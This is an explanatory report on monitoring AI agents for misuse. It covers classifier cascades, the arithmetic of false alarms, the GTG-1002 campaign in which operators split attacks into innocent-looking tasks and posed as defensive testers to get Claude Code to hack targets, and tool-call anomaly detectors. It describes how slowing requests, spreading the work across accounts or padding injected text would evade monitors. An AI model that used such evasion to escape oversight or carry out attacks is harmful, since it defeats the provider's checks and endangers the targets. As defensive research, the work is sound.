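# Detecting and preventing misuse of AI agents as they become more capable and make fewer mistakes

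## What agent monitors observe and what they assume about capability

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email client. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers let customers run agents on their models for programming, research and office work. Some customers misuse them, and *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites reports ranging from large-scale cyberattacks to surveillance for authoritarian governments. The provider (the company that runs the model) can refuse a request, stop a run or close an account, but it has to notice the misuse first.

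A monitor is a program, often another language model, that scores an agent's activity for signs of harm. Every monitor is built on some assumption about how a misused agent behaves, for instance that it makes mistakes or that it works faster than any person could. Agents now complete longer tasks and fail less often than they did a year ago, so some of these assumptions will stay accurate longer than others.

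### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a shop's invoices carry the wrong date for customers in Tokyo. The agent searches the code for the word "invoice". This search is a tool call, a single request to a tool that includes the tool's name (search), its arguments (the word and the folder) and the response (a list of four files). The agent opens one of the files, finds that the code uses London time for the date, changes two lines and runs the shop's tests. One test fails because of a typing error. The agent corrects the error, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

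All of this is one session, a continuous run with its own context. The context is the text the model works from, and it does not carry over into the next session. The trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent did, which here is six tool calls with their responses and one failed test. An agent looking for a flaw to exploit leaves a rather similar trajectory, because it also searches, reads, edits a script, runs it and tries again.

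The provider receives the developer's prompt, the name and arguments of every tool call, and the tool's response, which the model needs to choose its next step. It also knows when each exchange took place and holds account data such as an email address, a payment card and an IP address. The provider can use any of these account details as a correlator, which is a detail used to group sessions that may belong together.

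The provider does not see the developer's own machine. Tests run there, and only the text that the tool returns reaches the provider. A program on that machine can store a complete plan and send the model one small task at a time, as happened in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The provider also does not see what the same person does with another company's model or with one that runs on private hardware. In an experimental attack that Brown and colleagues built, one model had the whole objective and assigned narrow tasks to a second model, and the monitor had access only to the second model's contexts.

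Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. When the parts run in separate sessions or accounts, this is called a distributed attack. A per-session monitor evaluates each session separately, so it can miss a distributed attack in which no single session looks suspicious. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier sessions or other accounts and uses it to evaluate later activity.

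### A cheap classifier first, a costlier one second

Most monitoring starts with single exchanges, a user's message and the model's reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having a second model reread every exchange could double the running cost if that model is about as capable as the first. Providers therefore use a cascade, in which a cheap classifier scores every exchange and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive classifier. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anybody, engineers can let it flag exchanges on weak suspicion.

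The first stage that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway while it reads and writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the cascade that Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For one mid-sized open model, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe passed roughly 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system combined the two scores with nearly equal weight. It used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. The system marked 0.05% of queries for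 refusal, which is not quite a false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a monitor wrongly flags), because some of those queries presumably deserved refusal.

Google's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to identify because defenders ask very similar questions. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as harmful if it scores above the upper one. It sends prompts that score in between to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that such a cascade can make fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and that the error falls further when the probe defers about 8% of cases to Flash, though the error bars are wide.

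False positive rates are much higher for users asking about security. The selected probe, working alone, wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions (how a famous breach worked, for example) and 11.5% of harmless security conversations with several turns. Flash alone wrongly flagged 14.1% of the security questions and 19.7% of the security conversations. The probe also missed 8.6% of plain attack prompts and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

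Even this first layer relies on an assumption about capability, that an attacker who gets past the classifier by disguising a request will get a worse answer. Disguises usually do have this effect. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two disguises of the kind that had beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and its accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A stronger model might lose much less accuracy, but the comparison covers only one model and cannot settle that.

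### Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

Two more measures matter from here on. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful, and it depends on how common harm is in the first place:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, a base rate of one in 10,000, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, the provider pays for about 1,680 hours of work to find 90 abusers. If the provider bans flagged users automatically, it shuts out about 111 innocent users for every guilty one.

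Better recall barely helps, since precision would still be only 1% at 100% recall. For half of the alarms to be genuine at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine in every 100,000 harmless sessions. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when they set their thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They weighted a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack, so the errors mainly affect people who do legitimate security work.

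A second classifier can greatly improve precision. If the 10,089 alarms go to another classifier that keeps 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. Precision rises to around 45%, but the system misses nine more attacks. This only works if the second classifier does not make the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that this can hold in their own system, where the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers.

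Longer agent sessions, however, are more likely to include a false alarm, because each exchange can trigger one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange, a harmless session of 200 exchanges would have a 9.5% chance of at least one refusal if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in certain sessions, so the real figure should be lower, but a rate that is tolerable for a chatbot can still be a nuisance for an agent that runs for hours.

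Published experiments also tend to include a much higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does. A test with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one has a base rate about a hundred times that of the example above, so its precision will not carry over to real traffic. Some experiments instead report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so the monitor in the example would probably score about 0.95 or better even though 99 out of 100 of its alarms are false.

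### Longer tasks, fewer failures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026, but its 80% horizon at little more than one hour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 1.5 hours as the best 80% horizon of any model that April. By May the strongest models were near the limit of what the test could measure, and METR began to warn that values above 16 hours are unreliable. OpenAI's internal figures show a similar trend on real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research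 tasks* reports that the share of these tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about one hour and its 50% horizon is about 12, partly because it fails unexpectedly on some easy tasks. When METR replaced its results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the fitted 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper. Both estimates are uncertain, but an agent that can do a day's work and still fails at a ten-minute task is still making mistakes that a monitor could detect.

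Higher accuracy does not make agents' behaviour regular either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times on each task in two test suites, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and the model's ability to predict its own failures, improved only slightly, although the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. Agents that chose similar kinds of action from run to run still varied the order of those actions. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, perhaps because they have more ways to reach a solution. A monitor that looks for errors will find fewer of them, and a monitor that looks for unusual sequences of actions will still have to allow for wide variation in normal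 behaviour.

How far the growth in task length carries over to messy work is in dispute. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's data, 80% horizons on real research grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's tests would predict. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), contains evidence for both sides. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises it as showing that some abilities still grow exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. For misuse, the gains on checkable tasks probably matter most, since much of a break-in is checkable, such as whether a password opens an account.

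### Five kinds of evidence

A detector can draw on five kinds of evidence. The grouping is original to this report, and the report's remarks about capability are conjecture except where a source supports them.

1. The agent's mistakes, such as failed commands, calls to tools that do not exist and invented results. A stronger agent makes fewer of them, so this evidence weakens, and the slips that remain look much like those of harmless agents.

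2. Speed and volume. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, so a stronger agent may leave a quick but short trail. Heavy use is also becoming normal: the median daily spending on coding agents that TechRadar reports for OpenAI's researchers reached $2,400 in October 2026.

3. Similarity between the pieces of a split task. A stronger planner can probably word the pieces so that they have less in common. Stronger agents can also take on bigger pieces, though, and a bigger piece gives away more of the purpose.

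4. The harmful result itself, such as a working exploit or a copied database. The attacker needs it however good the agent is, which makes this evidence hard to remove. But a faster agent leaves less time between the first sign and the damage, and the result may sit on a machine that the provider cannot see.

5. The identity of the user. Fewer mistakes by the agent do nothing to weaken this evidence, and its relative value grows as the agent's behaviour gives less away. Stronger models may, on the other hand, make it easier to forge documents or keep up many false accounts, and a thief who takes over an account inherits its owner's good name.

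## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and how Anthropic found it

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Its investigators concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and published its account two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group attacked roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic’s AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

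Anthropic believes that GTG-1002 ran the first documented large cyberattack that needed little human intervention. In an earlier case, from June 2025, people had still directed the attack throughout. Anthropic also briefly described how it caught GTG-1002, so there is at least one real attack to check the five kinds of evidence against.

### Small tasks and a false story

The group's own program, which Anthropic calls a framework, gave Claude one task after another, tracked each attack's progress, moved the attack from phase to phase and collected the results of many sessions. Claude Code carried out the tasks with ordinary open-source security tools, which the group connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators gave an innocent reason for it by claiming to work for legitimate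 cybersecurity firms and telling Claude it was helping with a defensive test.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. Operators entered targets, and the framework set Claude to work on several of them in parallel. Claude surveyed each target's systems, searched them for weaknesses and tested what it found. It then collected credentials and used them to reach further systems. It sorted the stolen data by intelligence value and wrote documentation so that other operators could take over. Claude kept its notes in files, so an interrupted campaign could resume in a new session.

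People approved the move from surveying targets to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter blog post with the same title, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. In one of the full report's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

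Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the attacks, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework, which was the hardest part. He thinks the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

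It is unclear how much of the plan any single Claude session contained. Anthropic writes that Claude carried out individual tasks without access to the wider malicious context. But it also says that the framework used Claude to split attacks into tasks for sub-agents, and that Claude's notes recorded stolen credentials and the complete progress of an attack. A session that divides up an attack or writes its history contains much of that context. A monitor that checks each session separately might therefore have been able to detect the attack from a few sessions, even if most of the others looked harmless.

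### What set off the investigation

Anthropic's 13-page report has one sentence about what alerted the company to the campaign: "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It gives no threshold or time span, and it does not specify whether "sustained" refers to the number of requests, the hours of activity or a run of weak alarms.

Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described the detection in sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic has several systems that look for suspicious activity, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which search data for patterns that an analyst has written in advance. One of these systems raised an alarm within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity, and a person began to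 investigate immediately. Graham did not say which system it was.

Classifiers and YARA rules mostly examine content, while "sustained" seems to refer to duration. Both accounts would be true if single exchanges triggered alerts that were too weak to act on until enough of them accumulated. This is a guess, but it fits Klein's remarks to VentureBeat that each query looked legitimate in isolation and that "only in aggregate did the attack pattern emerge." However, he may have been describing what investigators saw afterwards.

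Anthropic's report does not list three categories of detection indicators, though VentureBeat also credits it with them. It does give two measurements that Anthropic used to show that a model rather than a person was doing the work. One is speed. At the peak, Claude made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", according to the blog post. Anthropic originally put the speed at thousands of requests per second and corrected the post the next day. The wrong figure, perhaps a thousand times too high, still circulates, for example in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* by Lee, the head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

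Anthropic also measured a large gap between the amount of data that went into Claude and the amount of text that came out. It takes this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen data and not writing explanations for a human reader.

Both measurements are good evidence that an account is automated, but they are poor evidence of crime. A monitor that flagged accounts on these grounds alone would mostly flag programmers doing legitimate work. A company that runs a dozen coding agents in parallel can easily make several requests per second, and an agent that reads a large code base to change two lines takes in far more text than it writes.

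Over the ten days after the alarm, Anthropic's investigators worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as they found them. They must have linked sessions and accounts to one another, but Anthropic has not published how. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which concerns companies that harvested Claude's answers to train their own models, lists request metadata and infrastructure indicators as the company's means of attribution. Anthropic may have used similar methods for GTG-1002. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups. The logs also showed that the attackers worked mostly between nine and six, did not work at weekends, and apparently paused on a Chinese holiday. He offered this timetable as circumstantial evidence of who they were, though a shared timetable could also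 help link accounts.

Lee considers two weeks a fast response to such a complex case, but he worries about how much faster the attack was than its detection. The corrected request rate does not remove that concern. The two examples in Anthropic's report total three to ten hours of agent work, so the group had time to repeat such a sequence many times before anyone at Anthropic looked.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, brought in the authorities and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. It also began developing prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks early and new methods for investigating large distributed attacks. Its analysts used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the investigation.

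### Errors as a limit on the attacker

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic concludes that this "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". The report partly supports the claim that these errors limited the damage, but it gives no evidence that they helped Anthropic notice the attack.

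Claude's errors certainly made extra work for the group. Anthropic writes that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, and Graham told Congress that this limited the operation's effectiveness. But Anthropic does not say how often Claude was wrong or attribute any failed break-in to an invented result. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that hallucination may explain why the group succeeded against so few targets. SC Media puts the success rate at roughly 10–17% and points out that the targets' defences may have worked. The review times in Anthropic's examples are also short. If twenty minutes was enough to check six hours of work, the errors did little to hinder the group.

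The agent's errors matter more to an attacker who wants to run a campaign without people. Suppose a campaign has five stages, each of which needs a correct result from the one before, and the agent gets each stage right 80% of the time. Without checks, all five stages come out right in about 33% of campaigns. A human operator who checks each result can have the agent repeat a failed stage, so the campaign can continue. If the agent gets each stage right 95% of the time, the unchecked campaign succeeds 77% of the time. At 99% per stage, it succeeds 95% of the time, and human checks would add little. The numbers are invented and real stages are not independent, but the example shows how a modest fall in the error rate could make most human review unnecessary.

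Some of the errors are easy to catch even without a better model. The framework can detect a false password automatically by trying it. Deciding whether a document is secret or has been on a public website for years takes more judgment, so mistakes about this probably hold attackers back for longer.

Fewer errors would not necessarily make the attack fully autonomous. Graham listed the need for human approval as a limitation separate from hallucination. An intelligence service may want an officer to decide whether to break into a foreign ministry, no matter how reliable the agent is, because a mistake would have political consequences.

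Anthropic does not mention failed logins, invented credentials or repeated commands among the signs that led it to the group. Errors may have contributed indirectly to detection, since an agent that follows a false lead makes more requests and stays active longer. Anthropic could also see the tools' error messages, but no published evidence shows that either the extra activity or the messages helped it find the group.

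Errors have served as evidence of AI use in another case. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity on UTA0388, another group with suspected links to China. Volexity concluded that the group used language models, partly because of the "nonsensical decisions made" in its campaigns and partly because of their tempo and variety. But inferring which tools attackers used is a different problem from identifying one abusive customer among many who use the same model.

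### A more accurate agent and a more patient operator

The table lists the signals that Anthropic and its staff have named. The last two columns are inference.

| Signal | Its role in the case | If the agent makes fewer errors | If the operator slows the agent down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained activity | Triggered detection, according to the report | Weakens a little, because there are fewer retries | Lasts longer but is thinner on any given day |
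| Several requests per second | Evidence that a model did the work | Remains | Disappears |
| Much data in, little text out | Evidence that a model did the work | Remains | Remains |
| Content that classifiers or YARA rules match | Graham's testimony suggests that one such system raised the alarm | Mostly remains | Remains |
| A pattern across many tasks | Made the attack recognisable, according to Klein | Remains | Remains if the monitor's memory goes back far enough |
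| Office hours | Evidence of who the attackers were | Fades if the agent needs fewer approvals | Remains, but a timer can disguise it |

A more accurate agent would have hidden very little from Anthropic, because the named signals hardly depend on mistakes. A slower agent would not have stood out for its speed, but speed was weak evidence of abuse anyway. Slowing down would do more to hide sustained activity, because a monitor that adds up alarms over one day could miss a campaign that spreads the same alarms over a month.

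Sending requests more slowly makes a campaign take longer, although an attacker can recover much of the lost time by using more accounts. A campaign of 30,000 requests takes about four hours at two requests per second and about a week at one every 20 seconds. Ten accounts working in parallel at the slower rate would finish in about 17 hours. No single account's speed would stand out, but the attacker would have to keep ten sets of registration details, payments and network addresses separate.

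The content of the tasks is harder to disguise. Sorting another organisation's data by intelligence value is an odd request in a defensive test, however quickly or accurately the agent does it. A careful operator could move that step to a model on private hardware and use Claude only for work that resembles ordinary security testing. The provider would then see less of the operation, though the operator would have to sort the data with a weaker model.

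### What outsiders could check

Security specialists objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attacking computers or the fingerprints of their files that other organisations can look for in their own records. Murray explains that without them, defenders cannot tell whether the same campaign hit them too. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher quoted by CyberScoop, found nothing in the report to act on and said that existing tools already detect the techniques it describes. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know where the model had hallucinated and how often people had intervened.

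According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it attributed the campaign to China, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it.

Klein answered that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology companies, research laboratories and others it has information-sharing agreements with. "Within private circles, we are sharing", he told CyberScoop, but the company did not want to give them to the general public. Graham testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers, who could then look for the same group among their own customers. This reasonably answers the complaint that nobody could use the findings. However, it does not help anyone outside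 those circles verify them, and an organisation without an agreement still could not check its own network for the indicators.

MITRE, a nonprofit, has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attack techniques. The entry matches GTG-1002's actions to 26 techniques and sub-techniques, from scanning networks to creating a hidden account for later access. This gives defenders a standard description to compare with other attacks. But MITRE cites Anthropic's own report for nearly all of the entry and lists no addresses or file fingerprints, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's account. Anthropic has become more open, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does include indicators of compromise, as Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*.

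Indicators would have helped possible victims, but another provider building a similar monitor would need to know how many accounts the group used, which rule raised the alarm, over what period it counted activity, and how many innocent customers the same rule flagged. Anthropic published none of this, so nobody outside the company can estimate the monitor's precision. Its recall is harder to estimate, perhaps even for Anthropic, because similar campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

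GTG-1002 may also be an unusual case. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for a Chinese state group to choose a major American model whose provider was likely to detect it. She suspects that the group wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. It may also have had a more ordinary reason, such as Claude Code being the best tool available. But a group that cared more about secrecy could have run a private model.

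## Anomaly detection on sequences of tool calls

Anomaly detection looks for departures from ordinary behaviour instead of known signs of abuse. Engineers train a model on trajectories from normal agent sessions and flag any session that differs from them. Security teams have long used this method on network traffic. Its main advantage is that it can catch attacks nobody foresaw, but it can also flag harmless sessions that happen to be unusual.

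Most published detectors of this kind look for hijacked agents, not abusive customers. An agent is hijacked through prompt injection when an outsider plants instructions in an email or a web page and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. The agent then departs from its user's task, which a detector can look for. An agent working for an abusive customer does what its user asked, so a detector would have to identify the whole task as unusual. Results on hijacked agents therefore probably overstate how well the same design would work against abusive customers.

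### From tool calls to a graph

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) presents a detector for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, the standard GTG-1002 used to connect its hacking tools. After a session ends, the detector converts it into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), and then classifies the session.

Each tool call becomes a node in a graph. If an agent opens a file of customer records and then emails the contents to an outside address, the graph has two nodes, joined by an edge because the second call directly follows the first. The program adds another edge, for data flow, if text from the file appears in the arguments of the email call. It searches later arguments for the first 50 characters of a response, or for any of its first five words that has more than four letters. It skips responses of more than 1,000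 characters because long texts match by accident, so a large stolen file would leave only the edge for order.

Each node also has features that describe its call, and Zavrak compared two kinds. Metadata features are the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text so that identical texts give the same number, while similar texts usually give unrelated ones. Content features represent the meaning of the arguments and the response. A small language model converts each into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The model reads only the first 512 characters of each text.

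A graph neural network then mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours twice, so the node for the email also holds information about the file. The program takes the average and maximum of the results across all nodes, which gives every session a description of the same length. A classifier uses this description to label the session harmless or attacked.

The network learns from labelled examples of both classes, so it is not an anomaly detector in the strict sense. Zavrak also tried a version closer to one, training it first on harmless sessions alone and then on labelled ones. This version did no better than the ordinary one when all the labels were used, and clearly worse when only a tenth were used (an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.800).

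### Text matters more than structure

Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions on 80 tasks, such as managing files or searching a database. In the attacked sessions, the attacker altered the tools' inputs, their outputs or both. The graph network reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata features, which is not far above guessing, and 0.917 with content features. Most of the evidence was in the text because the attacks changed what the calls contained much more than which tools the agent called.

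The graph contributed little. A plain neural network that used the same content features but ignored the edges scored 0.896. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, scored highest at 0.975. It used only the average and maximum of each session's embeddings, with no information about order or data flow. It caught 92.7% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the harmless ones.

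That false positive rate would be far too high for a provider. In the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 harmful ones, XGBoost would catch about 93 attacks and raise about 71,000 false alarms. It might still be useful as a low-compute first stage in a cascade.

Results also depended on the kind of attack. In one run of the graph network, recall was 0.869 when the attacker had altered both inputs and outputs, 0.818 when only outputs had changed, and 0.368 when only inputs had changed, though that last group had just 57 sessions. Replacing one file path with another hardly changes an embedding, even if the new path leads to payroll data. On ATBench, a second dataset with subtler attacks and typically two or three calls per session, the graph network scored 0.762, with a false positive rate of 26%, and the best of the simpler classifiers scored 0.784, with a rate of 21%.

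A more common test procedure would have given a much higher metadata score. When Zavrak assigned sessions to the training and test sets at random, a graph network with metadata features scored 0.898. Keeping all sessions of a task in the same set lowered the score by 25.8 points, to 0.640. Each task uses its own small group of tools, so a random split lets the classifier memorise which combinations of tool, argument hash and response length were associated with attacks on that task. The same combinations then appear in the test set. With content features, the score fell by only 10.1 points, from 0.992 to 0.891. Customers bring new tasks every day, so the lower scores are the better guide to real use.

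Keeping tasks apart may still not be enough. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on one public benchmark and tested them on another. Their text classifier scored 0.999 on the first and 0.520 on the second. The same type of classifier scored 0.996 on the second benchmark after training on it, so the low score was not because that benchmark was too hard. The original classifier had mostly learned to recognise the first benchmark's wording. Five fixed phrases appeared in nearly all of that benchmark's hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, and a simple search for them scored 0.998. Zavrak's scores may have benefited from similar giveaways, since nobody has tested the trained detector on a dataset from a different source.

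Attackers can also evade detectors by manipulating features they control. Some of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained relied on the length of tool responses, which an attacker can increase by planting a longer text. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text reduced one detector's recall from 77% to 3%, and another's from 68% to zero. The researchers did not check whether the longer text would still have hijacked the agent.

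An earlier detector, described in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026), wrongly flagged 10 of 15 harmless workflows. Zavrak cites this as a false positive rate of 66.7%, though 15 workflows are too few for a precise rate. One of the flagged workflows queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and was labelled as data theft. The detector had been trained mainly on attacks, so it had learned to treat almost any series of actions as a threat. But a monthly report and a theft can consist of the same calls in the same order, and then only the text of the calls distinguishes them.

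### Templates of normal work and lists of mistakes

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the original idea of anomaly detection because it learns only from normal sessions. Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested it on two agents with fixed workflows, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. The program uses past sessions to infer which tools normally come before which others, and arranges the tools in levels. It then cuts each session into short sequences that follow those levels. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to the orthopaedics department.

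TraceAegis immediately flags a new session if its tools appear in an order that the template does not contain. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. For example, a session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department is flagged even though the order of calls is normal.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 96% of abnormal sessions at the clinic and 93% in purchasing. The test set had roughly equal numbers of normal and abnormal sessions, so its accuracy implies false positive rates of about 3% and 7%. In a separate trial, a technology company's internal testers disturbed the workflow of an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities, and TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 disturbed sequences. Liu, Ruan and colleagues give no false positive rate for that trial.

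These are respectable results for agents that do the same job every day, but a general programming agent has no such routine. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents vary the order of their actions even when they repeat a task. A provider's customers also set millions of different tasks, and a template that allowed for all this variation would exclude very little. TraceAegis might suit a company that runs a purchasing agent better than it suits the provider of the underlying model.

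*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines three types of anomaly, all of which are mistakes that can occur without an attacker. An agent may fail because of faulty reasoning or a wrong action, such as a call with invalid parameters. It may reach its goal but take unnecessary steps, such as repeating a loop. Or it may continue when the task is impossible or already finished.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues took successful trajectories, inserted a mistake at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there. This gave them 63,484 trajectories, half of them faulty, with the position of each mistake known. They trained a small language model on most of these and tested it on the rest. It caught about 82% of the anomalies. In about 54% of cases it also identified the faulty step and described the fault acceptably, while models of similar size without this training did so in less than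 10%. When they left one field of tasks out of training, the model detected anomalies in that field about as well, but its success rate at locating the mistake fell from 53% to 38%.

TrajAD finds the exact step where an agent made a mistake so that the agent can go back to the point before it and try again. It would work poorly as a misuse detector because it would classify an agent that copied a database to an outside server with no unnecessary steps as normal, and would classify the programming agent in the earlier example, which made a typing error and had to run its tests twice, as anomalous.

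### Counting errors in a 50-step job

A misuse monitor could still count errors, on the theory that an agent attacking an unfamiliar system makes more of them than an agent doing routine work. The following illustration shows how such a monitor depends on capability. Suppose that a job takes 50 steps, that each step goes wrong with probability p, that errors are independent, and that the monitor flags any session with at least two errors. Then

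P(no errors) = (1 − p)^50

P(at least two errors) = 1 − (1 − p)^50 − 50p(1 − p)^49

| Error rate per step | No errors | Exactly one error | At least two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| 1% | 61% | 31% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

At an error rate of 5%, the monitor flags 72% of sessions. At 0.1%, it flags about one in 850, and 95% of sessions contain no errors, so no rule that counts errors could flag them. Counting errors helps detect attacks only if attacks produce more errors than ordinary work. If both have a 5% error rate, the monitor flags 72% of each and can't distinguish them.

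The threshold can fall as agents improve, because a single error becomes suspicious when harmless agents hardly ever make mistakes. This keeps false alarms down, but the monitor then misses most of the attacks it used to catch. Suppose that attacks always produce three times as many errors per step as harmless work. With error rates of 3% for attacks and 1% for harmless work, flagging every session with at least two errors catches 44% of attacks and 9% of harmless sessions. After a tenfold improvement, to 0.3% and 0.1%, flagging every session with at least one error catches 14% of attacks and 5% of harmless sessions. The threshold cannot fall further, because this kind of monitor needs at least one error to count.

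Another reply is that many failures in an attack do not come from the model. Even a very capable agent can find out which of 20 servers accept a stolen password only by trying it, and the other servers will refuse the login. By contrast, the credentials that Claude invented during GTG-1002 were the model's own mistakes, and a better model should invent fewer. Engineers could therefore count refused logins and denied permissions separately from mistyped commands and calls to tools that do not exist. The refusals should remain useful evidence for longer as models improve, though a better agent may need fewer attempts, and harmless administrators who forget a password are refused too.

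Zavrak's detector does not count errors, so this arithmetic does not apply to it directly. But the responses it reads include error messages, and the study does not measure how much these contribute to detection. The detector depends mainly on attacks changing the text of tool calls in a way that an embedding can register. A more accurate agent would not obviously make attacks harder to detect this way, but the low recall for altered inputs suggests that a more careful attacker would.

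### A baseline from last year's model

Any learned baseline also reflects how the models in its training data used tools. A new model may call tools in a different order, write longer arguments or finish in half the steps. This change, called drift, could cause the detector to flag harmless sessions because they look unfamiliar, or miss attacks because they no longer resemble the old ones.

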